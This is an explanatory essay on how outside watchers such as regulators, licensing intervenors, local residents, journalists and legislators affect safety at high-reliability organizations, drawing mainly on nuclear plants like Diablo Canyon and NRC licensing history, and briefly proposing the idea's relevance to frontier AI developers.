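# Outside watchers and organizational reliability: intervenors, communities, journalists and legislators in hazardous industries and in frontier AI

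## What is a high-reliability organization, and who watches it from outside?

A high-reliability organization is one that runs a very hazardous operation at high capacity with very few serious failures. Air traffic control is the usual example. Controllers handle a huge volume of flights, one mistake can kill hundreds of people, and collisions hardly ever happen. A group of social scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study these organizations in the mid-1980s, and other researchers have since applied their ideas to hospitals and power grids. Most of this work concerns what happens inside the organization, such as how it trains people, who makes decisions in an emergency, and what happens to someone who admits an error. The Berkeley researchers also argued that hazardous organizations stay careful partly because outsiders watch them.

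Outside watchers are people and groups outside an organization, other than its owners, who observe its safety and can raise an alarm. For a nuclear power plant, they might include a citizens' group that opposes the plant's license, the town next door, a newspaper reporter and a committee of Congress. If the Berkeley researchers are right, any organization that handles a dangerous technology needs such watchers, however good its staff. That may include frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and do much of their work on those models in private.

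### The Berkeley studies

The founders had an unusual mix of backgrounds. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts taught organizational behavior in the business school. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the psychologist Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

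*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that earlier research on large organizations doing complex, dangerous work under time pressure had generally concluded that most of them will fail spectacularly at some point. Ordinary organizations learn by trial and error, but La Porte, in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), asks what happens when the next error may be the last trial. Some organizations in that position were doing far better than the research predicted, and the group wanted to know how.

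*The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the three organizations the researchers chose: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system; the electric operations and power generation departments of Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility; and the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years. They split up, so that one might work the flight deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned in the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. Bourrier, a sociologist who did her own fieldwork in nuclear plants, complains that the group otherwise left little record of its methods.

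The group was looking for high-reliability organizations, which are high-hazard, low-risk operations. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, define hazard as the harm that a failure would cause, and risk as that harm multiplied by the probability of the failure. Good management can't make a reactor core less deadly, but it can make an accident much less likely. High-reliability organizations also have to keep producing, so an air traffic system could not qualify by grounding every plane.

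The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that some technologies are bound to fail because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled when one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, small faults combine into an accident that the staff can neither understand nor stop. Backup devices may not help, because each one adds complexity. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's design makes them inevitable. If he is right, outside watchers can do little to prevent one at a nuclear plant once it is built.

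La Porte and Perrow were personally closer than this suggests. Bourrier notes that both had served on the special commission that President Carter convened after Three Mile Island, and Perrow commented on drafts of La Porte's work on Diablo Canyon. Scott Sagan cast the two theories as rivals, one optimistic and one pessimistic, in a 1993 book on nuclear weapons accidents. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) found the resulting debate frustrating because no evidence seemed able to settle it. For example, a plane crash seems to support Perrow's theory, while a long decline in plane crashes seems to support Berkeley's.

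### What the organization needs from outside

La Porte's list of what goes on inside a high-reliability organization is demanding. Staff need extraordinary technical competence. Jobs overlap, so that someone can take over when a person or a machine fails. When the pace of work rises, authority passes from the highest-ranking people to the most skilled. Managers reward people for reporting errors, including their own. All of this costs a lot of money and effort, and La Porte doubts that an organization can keep it up for long without reinforcement from outside. His chapter for NASA sets out the external conditions, which come to roughly these:

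- A body above the operating unit has a clear interest in reliable performance and can see how the unit is doing. Examples are a utility's headquarters, a higher military command, or an industry association such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews American nuclear plants.
- Groups with a stake in the operation are persistently present. La Porte's examples run from regulators and congressional committees to pilots who use air traffic control, state and local governments, citizen groups, professional peers and former employees.
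- Someone has the job of working across the boundary between the organization and these groups. Military liaison officers sit permanently in air traffic control centers, for instance. On an aircraft carrier, the nuclear engineering officers report problems to the captain and also to an office at naval headquarters in Washington.
- The watchers get full, credible and current information about how the system is performing, such as annual evaluations, safety statistics and early signs of trouble.

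He writes, "An abundance of external watchers seems crucial in attaining continuous, highly reliable operations". He argues that these watchers should be aggressive and knowledgeable, because such watchers make executives and regulators more likely to accept spending on reliability as legitimate. They also make the organization more likely to absorb the cost and to tolerate rules and internal demands that exist for the sake of safety. The benefit of safety spending is hard to demonstrate because it consists of accidents that do not happen, and insistent outsiders give managers a reason to keep paying for it.

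These conditions are in tension. In La Porte's account, operators insist on a great deal of discretion. They make quick decisions that nobody has time to review, and they sometimes break a formal procedure because following it would be more dangerous. They also report their own mistakes because they don't expect automatic blame. Outsiders who demand full information and want leaders to answer quickly for any slackening could easily undermine both the discretion and the reporting. A technician who expects a confession to end up in a congressional hearing has good reason to keep quiet. So the organization needs outsiders strong enough to make it spend on safety, but it also needs some protection from them in its daily work. Liaison officers and similar posts help by giving outsiders a regular channel that doesn't interrupt the control room. La Porte mentions that the presence of outside groups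 produces "occasional resentment", but he doesn't say how much pressure would be too much.

Some outsiders also push against caution. La Porte counts users among the watchers, and users complain about delays as well as danger. Airlines want their flights on time, and electricity customers want their power.

### How much the cases can prove

The Berkeley group picked organizations that already had excellent records. According to Bourrier, the researchers looked for places that continuously met or surpassed society's expectations, and they never meant to draw a large sample and test which organizations qualified. In a note to his chapter for NASA, La Porte writes that the findings come mainly from a few cases of each of three types of organization, that he cannot call these a systematic sample, and that nobody knows what the whole population would look like.

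That is a reasonable way to learn how success looks from the inside, but it cannot show what caused the success. Finding out whether watchers make organizations safer would require comparing well-watched organizations with poorly watched ones, or safe ones with unsafe ones, and the Berkeley studies have only the safe ones. La Porte cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as an example of good contact across the organization's boundary. But the commission, the federal regulator, stations two or three of them at every nuclear plant in the country, well run or not, so their presence cannot explain why Diablo Canyon ran better than others.

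Researchers also miss organizations that failed through bad luck. La Porte and Thomas remark that very hazardous operations that often fail tend to liquidate themselves. Researchers can visit only the survivors, some of which may have survived by chance.

The good record could have other causes. Leveson and colleagues, who approach the problem as engineers, argue that air traffic control is safe in large part because it was designed to be loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Carriers in peacetime have slack too, since the crew can delay or divert a plane. If that is right, the Berkeley cases are weak evidence against Perrow, because they were never the tightly coupled systems that worried him. They are also weak evidence that outside watchers improve reliability, since the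 engineering would account for much of their safety.

The theory's claims about outside watchers have less support than its claims about what happens inside the organization. Bourrier lists the six questions the group began with, which cover how such organizations come about, their structure, their decisions, their culture, their use of new technology and their design. None is directly about outside watchers, though the last touches on whether regulators could easily inspect a better-designed system. La Porte and Thomas say that they had no plan to study regulation at Diablo Canyon and took it up because the plant's behavior surprised them. Selection is also a problem, because an organization that lets social scientists roam around for months is probably more relaxed about outsiders than most. The group was therefore likely to find organizations that got on well with the people watching them.

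By contrast, the Berkeley group never considered NASA a high-reliability organization, according to Bourrier. Congressional committees have overseen the agency throughout its history, yet it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who worked on the Columbia investigation, shows in the same NASA volume how engineers and managers gradually came to treat damaged seals and foam strikes as normal. Poor communication between the agency's layers made the problem worse. Congress could hardly act on a warning sign that NASA's own technical experts had explained away. One agency is limited evidence, but the case suggests that outside watchers are of little use without good information, as La Porte's last condition would predict.

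### Four kinds of watcher

Regulators are better treated separately from watchers, although La Porte groups them together, because a regulator has legal authority over the organization and a watcher generally does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a plant or shut it down, and its resident inspectors have nearly complete access to the plant's information and review meetings. Most watchers see far less and have to persuade somebody else to act.

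Outsiders can also watch the regulator. Political scientists have long worried about "capture", in which an agency comes to identify with the industry it oversees. La Porte and Thomas explain why the theory would predict this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which deals closely with a small number of plants in a single industry. They add that Marver Bernstein, an early proponent of the theory, admitted in 1961 that it still lacked empirical support. Even so, an outsider might report that an inspector has grown too friendly with a plant, which the inspector is unlikely to do.

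An intervenor is a person or group that joins a licensing proceeding as a party, with the right to contest the application. State governments, local governments and citizen groups have all done this. An intervenor can read the application and the technical documents behind it, often with the help of a hired expert. It can then raise a contention, a specific and supported objection for the licensing board to decide. Of the outside watchers, intervenors have the most formal way to force an answer, but only when there is a license to contest.

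People who live near a hazardous site notice smoke, noise, trucks and sirens, and they hear things from neighbors who work there. Local officials around American nuclear plants see somewhat more, because utilities must run regular exercises in which local and state decision-makers spend a day simulating an accident, up to a possible evacuation of the region. Residents can complain, organize and press their elected officials, and they have a motive to do so because they would suffer first in an accident. But few of them can judge a maintenance record, and they may depend on the site for their jobs.

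La Porte does not name journalists, which is a strange omission. A journalist has no right to enter the site or demand its private records, and relies on sources, public records and interviews. But a journalist can publish without anyone's permission, and can protect an employee who would never speak up under their own name. After publication, someone with more power has to read the story and act on it.

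Legislators fit awkwardly among outside watchers because they have power. A committee can call executives to testify, demand documents, and ask the regulator why it missed a problem. The full legislature can rewrite the law or change an agency's budget. But legislators usually lack time and technical knowledge, and they tend to get involved late. La Porte observes that outside interests enter NASA's everyday life especially after a major failure, when there is an opening to air worries about its reliability.

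## How can being watched keep an organization careful?

La Porte's answer is mainly that insistent outsiders give managers a reason to keep spending money on safety. Outsiders may also find errors that the staff missed. Managers who expect an error to come out anyway may decide to report it themselves. Outsiders who remember old accidents may keep newer staff aware of them. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

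### Patrols and alarms

The most obvious benefit of a watcher is that someone new looks at the work and spots a mistake. But inspection requires a lot of staff. La Porte and Thomas cite estimates from the 1980s that each federal workplace safety inspector in the United States had 1,500 to 1,700 sites to cover. An overseer with so few inspectors has to rely partly on other people to notice problems.

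Political scientists worked out this idea for Congress and the federal agencies it supervises. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress had not lost control of the agencies, though many scholars had concluded otherwise because its members seemed to spend little time checking on them. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what an agency does, to find violations and discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

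The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction between patrols and alarms. Its example of a patrol is the annual budget hearings, at which committee members question agency heads. Its example of an alarm is from 2014, when CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at some of the department's hospitals and clinics. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

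Hazardous sites have the same two kinds of oversight. An inspector who walks around a nuclear plant is on patrol, while a citizens' group or a reporter can raise an alarm. Alarms use few of the overseer's resources, and Bawn accepts in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the prospect of one will by itself deter some agencies from straying.

She also points out, as a weakness, that the people who raise alarms are by definition people the agency's decisions affect. McCubbins returned to this problem ten years after the original article. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) explain that a legislator can learn what an agency is doing by monitoring it directly, reading its own report, or listening to an informed third party. Monitoring takes time, the agency may keep quiet about what matters, and the third party may mislead the legislator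 to get something it wants. A group that wants a nuclear plant closed has a reason to make a small fault sound like a large one. It may still be right about the fault, but the legislator needs to know its motives to judge how much to believe. Lupia and McCubbins are fairly optimistic that Congress can design procedures that still let it learn enough.

An alarm system also needs people who are willing and able to raise the alarm. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, that watchdog groups follow them less closely, and that a shrinking state press covers them less. Even small obstacles can keep people from complaining. When a Chicago center that took complaints about the police suddenly moved, filing one took some people more time. *Going the Extra Mile*, a study of complaint records around the move, found that the extra time deterred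 people from reporting misconduct, especially those who had gone to the police for help. Its model also suggests that the mix of complaints would change, so that a smaller share of complaints about failure to provide a service would be upheld and a larger share of complaints about constitutional violations would be.

Fire alarms have another weakness at a hazardous site. A veteran on a waiting list knows she is waiting, but a family living near a reactor cannot detect a wrongly drawn pipe or a badly maintained valve, and may notice nothing until there is an accident. The staff, or an inspector with the right to enter the site, must find such errors.

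### Two inspectors and 2,000 workers

The closest look at how an inspector's presence affects staff comes from the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, which opened in the mid-1980s after about a decade of dispute over its license. In early autumn 1989, its managers gave the Berkeley team nearly complete access. Over the next six months, the researchers spent more than 100 person-days there, at all hours. They interviewed over 100 people, sat in on management meetings, and watched control room crews hand over between shifts.

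La Porte and Thomas found managers who set themselves stricter standards than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, although going by the research on regulation they would have expected a company that did the minimum or tried to win the inspectors over. A manager in radiation protection, the unit that limits each worker's radiation dose, told them that inspectors tended to arrive expecting a cover-up. He would hand the inspectors a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and invite them to check whether his solutions were working.

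The plant had good commercial reasons for this candor. The commission had two resident inspectors at Diablo Canyon, where about 2,000 people worked at busy times. The inspectors could not hope to find most errors themselves, so the senior one insisted that the plant find and report its own problems. The commission could still fine the plant for a problem the plant had reported, but the penalty could be far heavier if the commission's staff found the problem first.

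In one case they found a mistake in an appendix to an engineering drawing, seven years after the plant had filed it. Although the mistake was quite small, the commission imposed a substantial fine and made the engineers review all their drawings for other mismatches with the actual plant. It treated the plant's failure to report the error as a sign that self-reporting had broken down. It was also concerned about safety, because maintenance crews plan repairs from the drawings and can do serious damage if the drawings are wrong.

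Residents had power beyond fines because they could hold up a restart or an important repair for days or weeks, and each reactor earned $2.4 million a day at full output. Nearly any change cost less than a long delay. When a resident hinted at feeling "more comfortable with" some change, managers therefore thought hard before refusing, even if they considered it unnecessary. Managers occasionally fought, but only when they believed that the commission's demand would make the plant less safe or that their own design would make it safer.

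Two people could therefore influence 2,000 without finding many errors themselves. Because they occasionally found one and could cause delays, the plant's own staff, who knew far more, had good reason to look for errors and report them to the pair.

However, quick cooperation can also be a way to limit regulators' scrutiny. *The Organization and Management of Nuclear Power Plants* (Carroll and Cebon, 1990) describes how managers at Maine Yankee, a plant in New England, met regulators' needs immediately so that the regulators would not have to deal with them repeatedly or go into the organization looking for problems. Carroll and Cebon, management researchers at MIT, consider this sensible because it spares the staff many outside demands. But inspectors also see less of the plant as a result, so the strategy could appeal to a plant with something to hide as well as to a well-run one.

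Diablo Canyon is only one plant, and La Porte and Thomas say they can't generalize from it to the rest of the industry. Their study is also mostly about the regulator. In a footnote they describe the local press, local governments and grassroots citizen groups as a strong informal presence around the plant, but they do not trace what any of these achieved. The study is good evidence that managers will disclose errors when an outsider might find them and can make the discovery expensive. It is much weaker evidence about citizen groups, which cannot delay a restart.

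### How many watchers are enough?

A simple calculation shows what groups without a regulator's powers might add. The numbers are illustrative, apart from the daily revenue of $2.4 million per reactor. Suppose a manager discovers an error that no outsider knows about. Reporting it means shutting one reactor for a day and losing that revenue. If the manager hides the error and an outsider finds it, the regulator shuts the reactor for ten days, which costs $24 million.

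If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the error costs *p* × $24 million on average. A manager who cares only about money will hide it whenever *p* is below 10%, because hiding it then costs less than $2.4 million.

Now suppose that each outside watcher has a 4% chance of finding the error. With one watcher, the manager still does better to hide it. If there are two and they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.2%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 7.8%, and the manager still does better to hide it. A third independent watcher raises the chance to 11.5%, and the manager then does better to report the error.

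That result depends on the watchers having separate sources of information. Suppose a citizens' group, a reporter and a legislative committee all work from the same safety report, which the company wrote. They can find the error only if it shows up in the report, so the chance of discovery stays near 4% however many people read it.

| Number of watchers | Chance of discovery, independent sources | Chance of discovery, same company documents |
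|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.8% | about 4% |
| 3 | 11.5% | about 4% |
| 10 | 33.5% | about 4% |

Even 4% is probably too high for the last column. A manager who has decided to hide an error will also try to keep it out of the report, and if that works, the chance of detection falls toward zero for every reader at once. One employee willing to talk to a reporter, or a radiation monitor owned by the neighbors, could therefore matter more than ten extra organizations reading the company's documents. Detection depends on how many separate routes the information has out of the plant. If two of the three watchers share a source, there are only two routes, and the chance of detection is back to 7.8%.

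Diablo Canyon's managers applied a similar principle to their internal checks. Three of the groups that reviewed safety on site reported to offices in San Francisco, some 200 miles away, and the plant manager had no authority over them. Groups could also earn credit for finding lapses in one another's work. La Porte and Thomas think the arrangement helped bad news travel upward and made outside watchers more confident that they were getting complete information.

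A regulator can get the same result with fewer watchers by changing the penalties. If being caught meant losing 30 days of output, the threshold would fall to 3.3%, and one watcher with a 4% chance would be enough. If the regulator instead treated honest reports so leniently that reporting meant losing only half a day, the threshold would be 5%, and two independent watchers would be enough. At Diablo Canyon, the commission widened the gap between the two losses by imposing heavier sanctions for errors that the plant had not reported.

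The chance of discovery also grows with time, if records survive. The drawing error came to light after seven years. If a single watcher has a 4% chance of discovering a problem each year, independent of other years, the chance over three years is 11.5%. But a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may care only about the 7.8% chance of discovery before then.

In this example, the watchers affect only the chance that an error is discovered. The regulator imposes the ten lost days, and if it ignores the watchers, the manager loses nothing except perhaps some reputation, however many errors they find. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) models the same dependence one level up, where a politician oversees the regulatory agency. The politician knows less than the agency, takes cues from the media, interest groups and constituents,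 and may investigate in response.

Real managers are often more conscientious than the one in the example. La Porte and Thomas criticize researchers for tending to assume that companies will conceal whatever they can. They cite a study of pollution control in Virginia, where firms complied with state law even though the chance of detection and the cost of breaking the law were both low. Equipment subsidies, concern for the company's image and a general dislike of risking a violation all contributed. At Diablo Canyon, the threat of sanctions had faded into the background, and professional pride did more to keep people careful from day to day. The example's arithmetic better describes less scrupulous organizations, where outside watchers also matter most.

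### Money and standing for safety staff

Inside any company, the people who check for safety compete for money with the people who make what it sells. At Diablo Canyon, the safety staff did very well in that competition. La Porte and Thomas counted 140 to 150 posts devoted to quality and safety, about 125 of them at the plant itself, or more than a tenth of its regular workforce of 1,100. These staff inspected repairs, audited procedures, checked documents for accuracy, and looked for the root causes of errors. The plant also convened about 130 technical review groups a year to work out why something had gone wrong. Much of this went well beyond what the commission required, and it produced a large and growing stock of written procedures.

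Each post cost the company an estimated $100,000, so the whole staff cost about as much as six days' lost output from one reactor. A manager could defend the expense on commercial grounds alone if it prevented one bad week a year. Under an unusual agreement with the state's utilities commission, the company also kept the revenue it earned once the plant ran above 58% of capacity, and the plant had averaged about 90% for the previous two years. Reliability was very profitable at Diablo Canyon, and that alone could explain some of the generosity toward safety staff.

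Still, La Porte and Thomas give the regulator some of the credit. They draw on a 1982 study of several agencies by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who found that tough enforcement can change who has influence inside a company. When inspections and penalties increase, larger firms hire experts to keep them out of trouble. These experts gradually gain authority, and can cite the threat of enforcement when they ask for something expensive, such as pollution-control equipment. At Diablo Canyon the process had gone further, and the compliance managers' outlook had become a large part of the company's own. Staff at all levels grudgingly admitted that the inspectors led them to do things they might otherwise have skipped.

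La Porte and Thomas write that a "push" from inside the plant and a matching "pull" from outside sustained these habits. The push came from engineers and operators who took pride in running the best plant in the industry, and from executives who rarely refused them money. Managers liked to tell a story, possibly untrue, about a senior vice president who noticed the shabby toilets in the operators' ready room and demanded the best ones in the industry. The pull came from the state utilities commission and especially the resident inspectors. La Porte and Thomas also list as a condition that everybody involved agreed the technology was both very useful and very dangerous, which outsiders who wanted the plant closed would not have accepted.

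Outside pressure does not always have this effect. La Porte and Thomas suggest that a company's reaction to a strong regulator may depend on what its managers think of the rules. Managers who consider the rules too severe resist them, while those who believe they understand safety better than the regulator may absorb the rules into a stricter system of their own, as at Diablo Canyon. Bardach and Kagan add that heavy-handed enforcement can be self-defeating once a company has good compliance managers, particularly if those managers feel that the regulator does not care what they think.

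Differences among American plants support the view that pressure alone is not enough. Carroll and Cebon cite a 1987 comparison in which American plants varied as much in how reliably they were available to run as plants in five other countries did. The American plants all had the same federal regulator, and Carroll and Cebon attribute much of the gap between good and bad plants to management. They also warn that scrutiny can reduce the money and talent available for safety. If the public thinks badly enough of nuclear power, qualified people may refuse to work at a plant, and a utility may give it too few resources because it sees no future in the business.

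### Remembering old accidents

Serious accidents often follow a warning that somebody could have remembered. Carroll and Cebon, drawing on earlier research, note that trouble at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio preceded the accident at Three Mile Island, and that two leaks of phosgene, a poisonous gas, preceded the 1984 disaster at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India. After Three Mile Island, Herman Dieckamp, the president of the utility that owned the plant, said that poor feedback from past experience had contributed significantly to its vulnerability.

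Outsiders might help an organization remember past accidents because they often stay involved as its staff change. Engineers retire and managers get promoted, but a group that residents formed after an accident may go on talking about it for decades, and a reporter can look up what a company promised last time. An organization that has to answer such people has a harder time treating an old accident as irrelevant. This seems only partly plausible to me, since the story outsiders keep alive may lack the technical detail an operator needs.

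Diablo Canyon was close to losing the generation that had learned its craft in the industry's early years, while budgets were tightening and new technology was making the plant more complex. La Porte and Thomas wondered whether the next generation would remember why it had to be so watchful. They don't claim that outsiders solve this problem, and no study described here tests whether they do. Watchers can lose interest too, especially when nothing goes wrong. By the time of the 1993 draft, the commission had gone from two resident inspectors at Diablo Canyon to one, and people took the change as a tribute to the plant's good record.

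## What did licensing intervenors do for nuclear safety?

Intervenors are a good test case for whether outside watchers make hazardous work safer, because American law gives them rights that residents and reporters lack. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to grant a hearing to any person whose interest a licensing decision may affect, and to admit that person as a party. Intervenors seldom discovered unknown engineering defects, and they almost never stopped a plant by winning a case. At their best, they forced the government or a utility to deal publicly with a problem that an engineer or a geologist had already noticed.

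### From public notice to appeal

A case begins when a company applies to build or run a reactor, or to extend its license. Once the NRC's staff accept the application for review, they publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, inviting requests for a hearing. Under rules the NRC adopted in 2004, a would-be intervenor usually has 60 days to file a petition, which is a short time to read an application of thousands of pages and find an expert who can criticize it.

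The petition has to establish standing, which means an interest that the decision could harm. People who live near the plant usually have standing. Economic and property interests can count too, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for intervenors by Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois.

Most petitioners find it hard to write an admissible contention. A general objection that the plant is unsafe in an earthquake would fail. A petitioner would do better to write that the application assumes a maximum earthquake of magnitude 6.5, that a published survey of a nearby fault supports 7.5, and that the plant therefore falls short of a particular NRC rule. The petitioner must support this with facts or expert opinion but does not have to prove it yet.

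A three-member licensing board, traditionally a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist, rules on the petition. If the board rejects every contention, it denies the petition and the petitioner gets no contested hearing. If it admits at least one, the intervenor faces the applicant and, in many cases, the NRC's staff, who also take part as a party and have often concluded that the plant is safe.

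The parties then exchange documents. *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023) describes this stage. It comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal nuclear research center that wants faster licensing. The staff file the application and their relevant correspondence with the applicant. In a case about the Clinch River site in Tennessee, this first file listed 432 documents. The applicant must also disclose relevant material. For a proposed reactor at North Anna in Virginia, the applicant's first disclosure listed 880 documents. All parties must update these lists monthly.

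Each side then submits written expert testimony, written rebuttals, and questions it would like the board to ask. Board members do most of the questioning at the oral hearing. Afterward, the board decides whether the applicant has proved its case on the disputed points, and it can approve the license, refuse it or attach conditions.

The loser can appeal to the five commissioners who head the NRC, but they review board decisions at their discretion. A separate panel used to hear these appeals, but the commissioners voted to abolish it in 1990, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*. After the commissioners, a party can go to a federal court of appeals.

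Only a party to an NRC licensing proceeding can challenge the license in court. In 2018 a company applied to store nuclear waste in West Texas, and the NRC refused to let Fasken, a local oil and gas business, intervene. Fasken and the state of Texas later sued over the license. Dykema's *Decision Alert* explains that the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in 2025, by six votes to three, because neither had become a party to the proceeding. At most they could have asked a court to review the refusal to admit them. A petitioner who fails to write an admissible contention therefore gets no hearing and usually cannot challenge the license in court either.

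### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must replace it quickly or the fuel will overheat and may melt. By 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was licensing large reactors based on calculations that these emergency systems would work.

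The first evidence of a problem came from the AEC's own engineers. In their tests on a small mock-up in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim criteria for the cooling systems in June 1971 and continued licensing plants. The next month, the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a critique. Citizen groups fighting individual plants took up the argument. Because the same objection kept coming up in separate cases, the AEC moved it into a single national hearing that opened in January 1972.

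The transcript ran to more than 20,000 pages. Daniel Ford and the physicist Henry Kendall cross-examined the AEC's witnesses at length for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The most damaging evidence came from the AEC's own staff, some of whom had advised against relying on the interim criteria, and from researchers at its laboratories, who also doubted them.

The AEC's final rules, issued at the end of 1973, were stricter. They lowered the limit on the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and prescribed in detail how companies had to do the calculations. The rules applied to every ordinary power reactor in the country, which makes them the largest change in reactor safety for which intervenors can claim some credit.

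Kendall and Ford were right that the AEC did not have the evidence for its confidence in reactors' emergency cooling systems, but they did not show that the systems would have failed. Larger experiments in Idaho later suggested that the systems would cool the fuel better than the 1973 rules assumed, and in 1988 the NRC let utilities use more realistic calculations.

### Calvert Cliffs

Baltimore Gas and Electric was building the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, and local groups worried about the hot water it would discharge into the bay. The dispute had little to do with accidents. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before they acted. But the AEC's rules did not require a licensing board to consider environmental harm other than radiation unless a party raised it, and the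 AEC would accept another agency's certificate that water quality was satisfactory.

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required the AEC to weigh the environmental costs of each plant for itself, whether or not anyone objected. The AEC chose not to appeal, rewrote its rules, and had to do new environmental reviews for many plants already under construction, which badly slowed licensing. The Calvert Cliffs plant went ahead and started up in 1975.

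The groups and their lawyers did find this problem themselves. They could because the flaw was in a published rule, so finding it took legal skill but no access to the plant. Hansell noticed the same pattern across the early lawsuits. Judges deferred to the agency on technical questions and on whether nuclear power was wise, and reversed it only when it had misread the law.

### Diablo Canyon before it opened

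The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which began as a group opposed to the Vietnam War, intervened in 1973 against the operating license for Diablo Canyon, the plant whose later good record the Berkeley researchers studied. Pacific Gas and Electric had obtained the plant's first construction permit in 1968, believing there was no major active fault nearby. But Shell geologists had found one, the Hosgri fault, about three miles offshore, and published their finding in 1971. The United States Geological Survey later judged that the fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

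The company had to reanalyze the plant for a much stronger earthquake and reinforce it. The intervenors argued that this was not enough, but a licensing board disagreed in 1979 and the appeal board upheld its decision in 1981. That September, the NRC issued a license to test the first reactor at low power.

Within days, a young engineer at the company noticed a mistake. The two reactors are roughly mirror images of each other, and the company had used a diagram of the second to calculate how an earthquake would shake equipment in the first. This mistake was far more serious than the drawing error for which the NRC later fined the plant. The NRC suspended the license in November 1981. Outside engineers then found more errors, and the company did not get its license back until 1984.

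An oil company's geologists found the fault, and a utility employee found the design error. The hearings had concentrated on earthquakes for years and missed that error. This is not very surprising, because a hearing examines the points that the parties dispute, and the parties could not dispute a calculation without knowing that it used the wrong diagram. The Mothers for Peace helped keep the company and the NRC under pressure about earthquakes, and after 1981 the appeal board reopened the case to examine how the company had checked its designs. But the Geological Survey was also pressing them about the fault, so it is hard to say how much reinforcement the company would have done without the intervenors.

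### Counting wins

By 1982, according to Hansell, the NRC had never denied a license for a power plant. In 1984 a licensing board refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality control during construction. After more hearings, Byron got its license later that year.

A better measure would be the number of contentions that boards admitted, the number that intervenors won, and the safety changes that followed. Nobody seems to have published a full count of all three, but there are partial counts. For example, someone without standing could ask a board to admit them at its discretion, and the NRC's proposed rule *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that boards had granted two such requests since 2004. One made no difference because the party had standing anyway, and the commissioners overturned the other.

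The law requires a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. No intervenors take part in these hearings, only the applicant and the NRC's staff. Burdick and colleagues list 13 of them from 2009 to 2019, and none reached a different conclusion from the staff's review. Two, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the Summer plant in South Carolina, led to added license conditions, mainly because of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Burdick and colleagues conclude that these hearings are a waste of time. They may be right, and the figures also suggest that a hearing does little when nobody taking part has a reason to disagree.

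Even a full count of intervenors' wins in contested hearings would miss a good deal of their influence. When the owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to renew its license, a coalition that included Grandmothers, Mothers and More for Energy Safety challenged its plans for detecting corrosion in a steel safety structure around the reactor. The licensing board admitted one contention, then declared it moot after the owner promised regular ultrasonic measurements of the corroded area. The groups then argued that the measurements would be too infrequent, and lost before the board, the commissioners and a federal court. Still, the plant ended up with more inspection than its owner had first proposed. The NRC's staff were looking into the same corrosion, so the groups can't take all the credit.

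Some effects leave no record. Hansell argues that the staff normally reviewed an application more thoroughly if they expected intervenors to cross-examine them about it. He also gives two examples of what intervenors found by persisting. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a fire had disabled for months, had only one room for spreading out its control cables, although the utility had claimed there was also a backup. A discharge permit for the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma would have allowed radioactive material into a river three miles upstream from the water intake of a large Tulsa suburb. Hansell wrote to help intervenors, and he picked cases that make them look good. His claim about the staff is still plausible, for the same reason that Diablo Canyon's managers reported their own errors.

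### Did intervention mainly buy delay?

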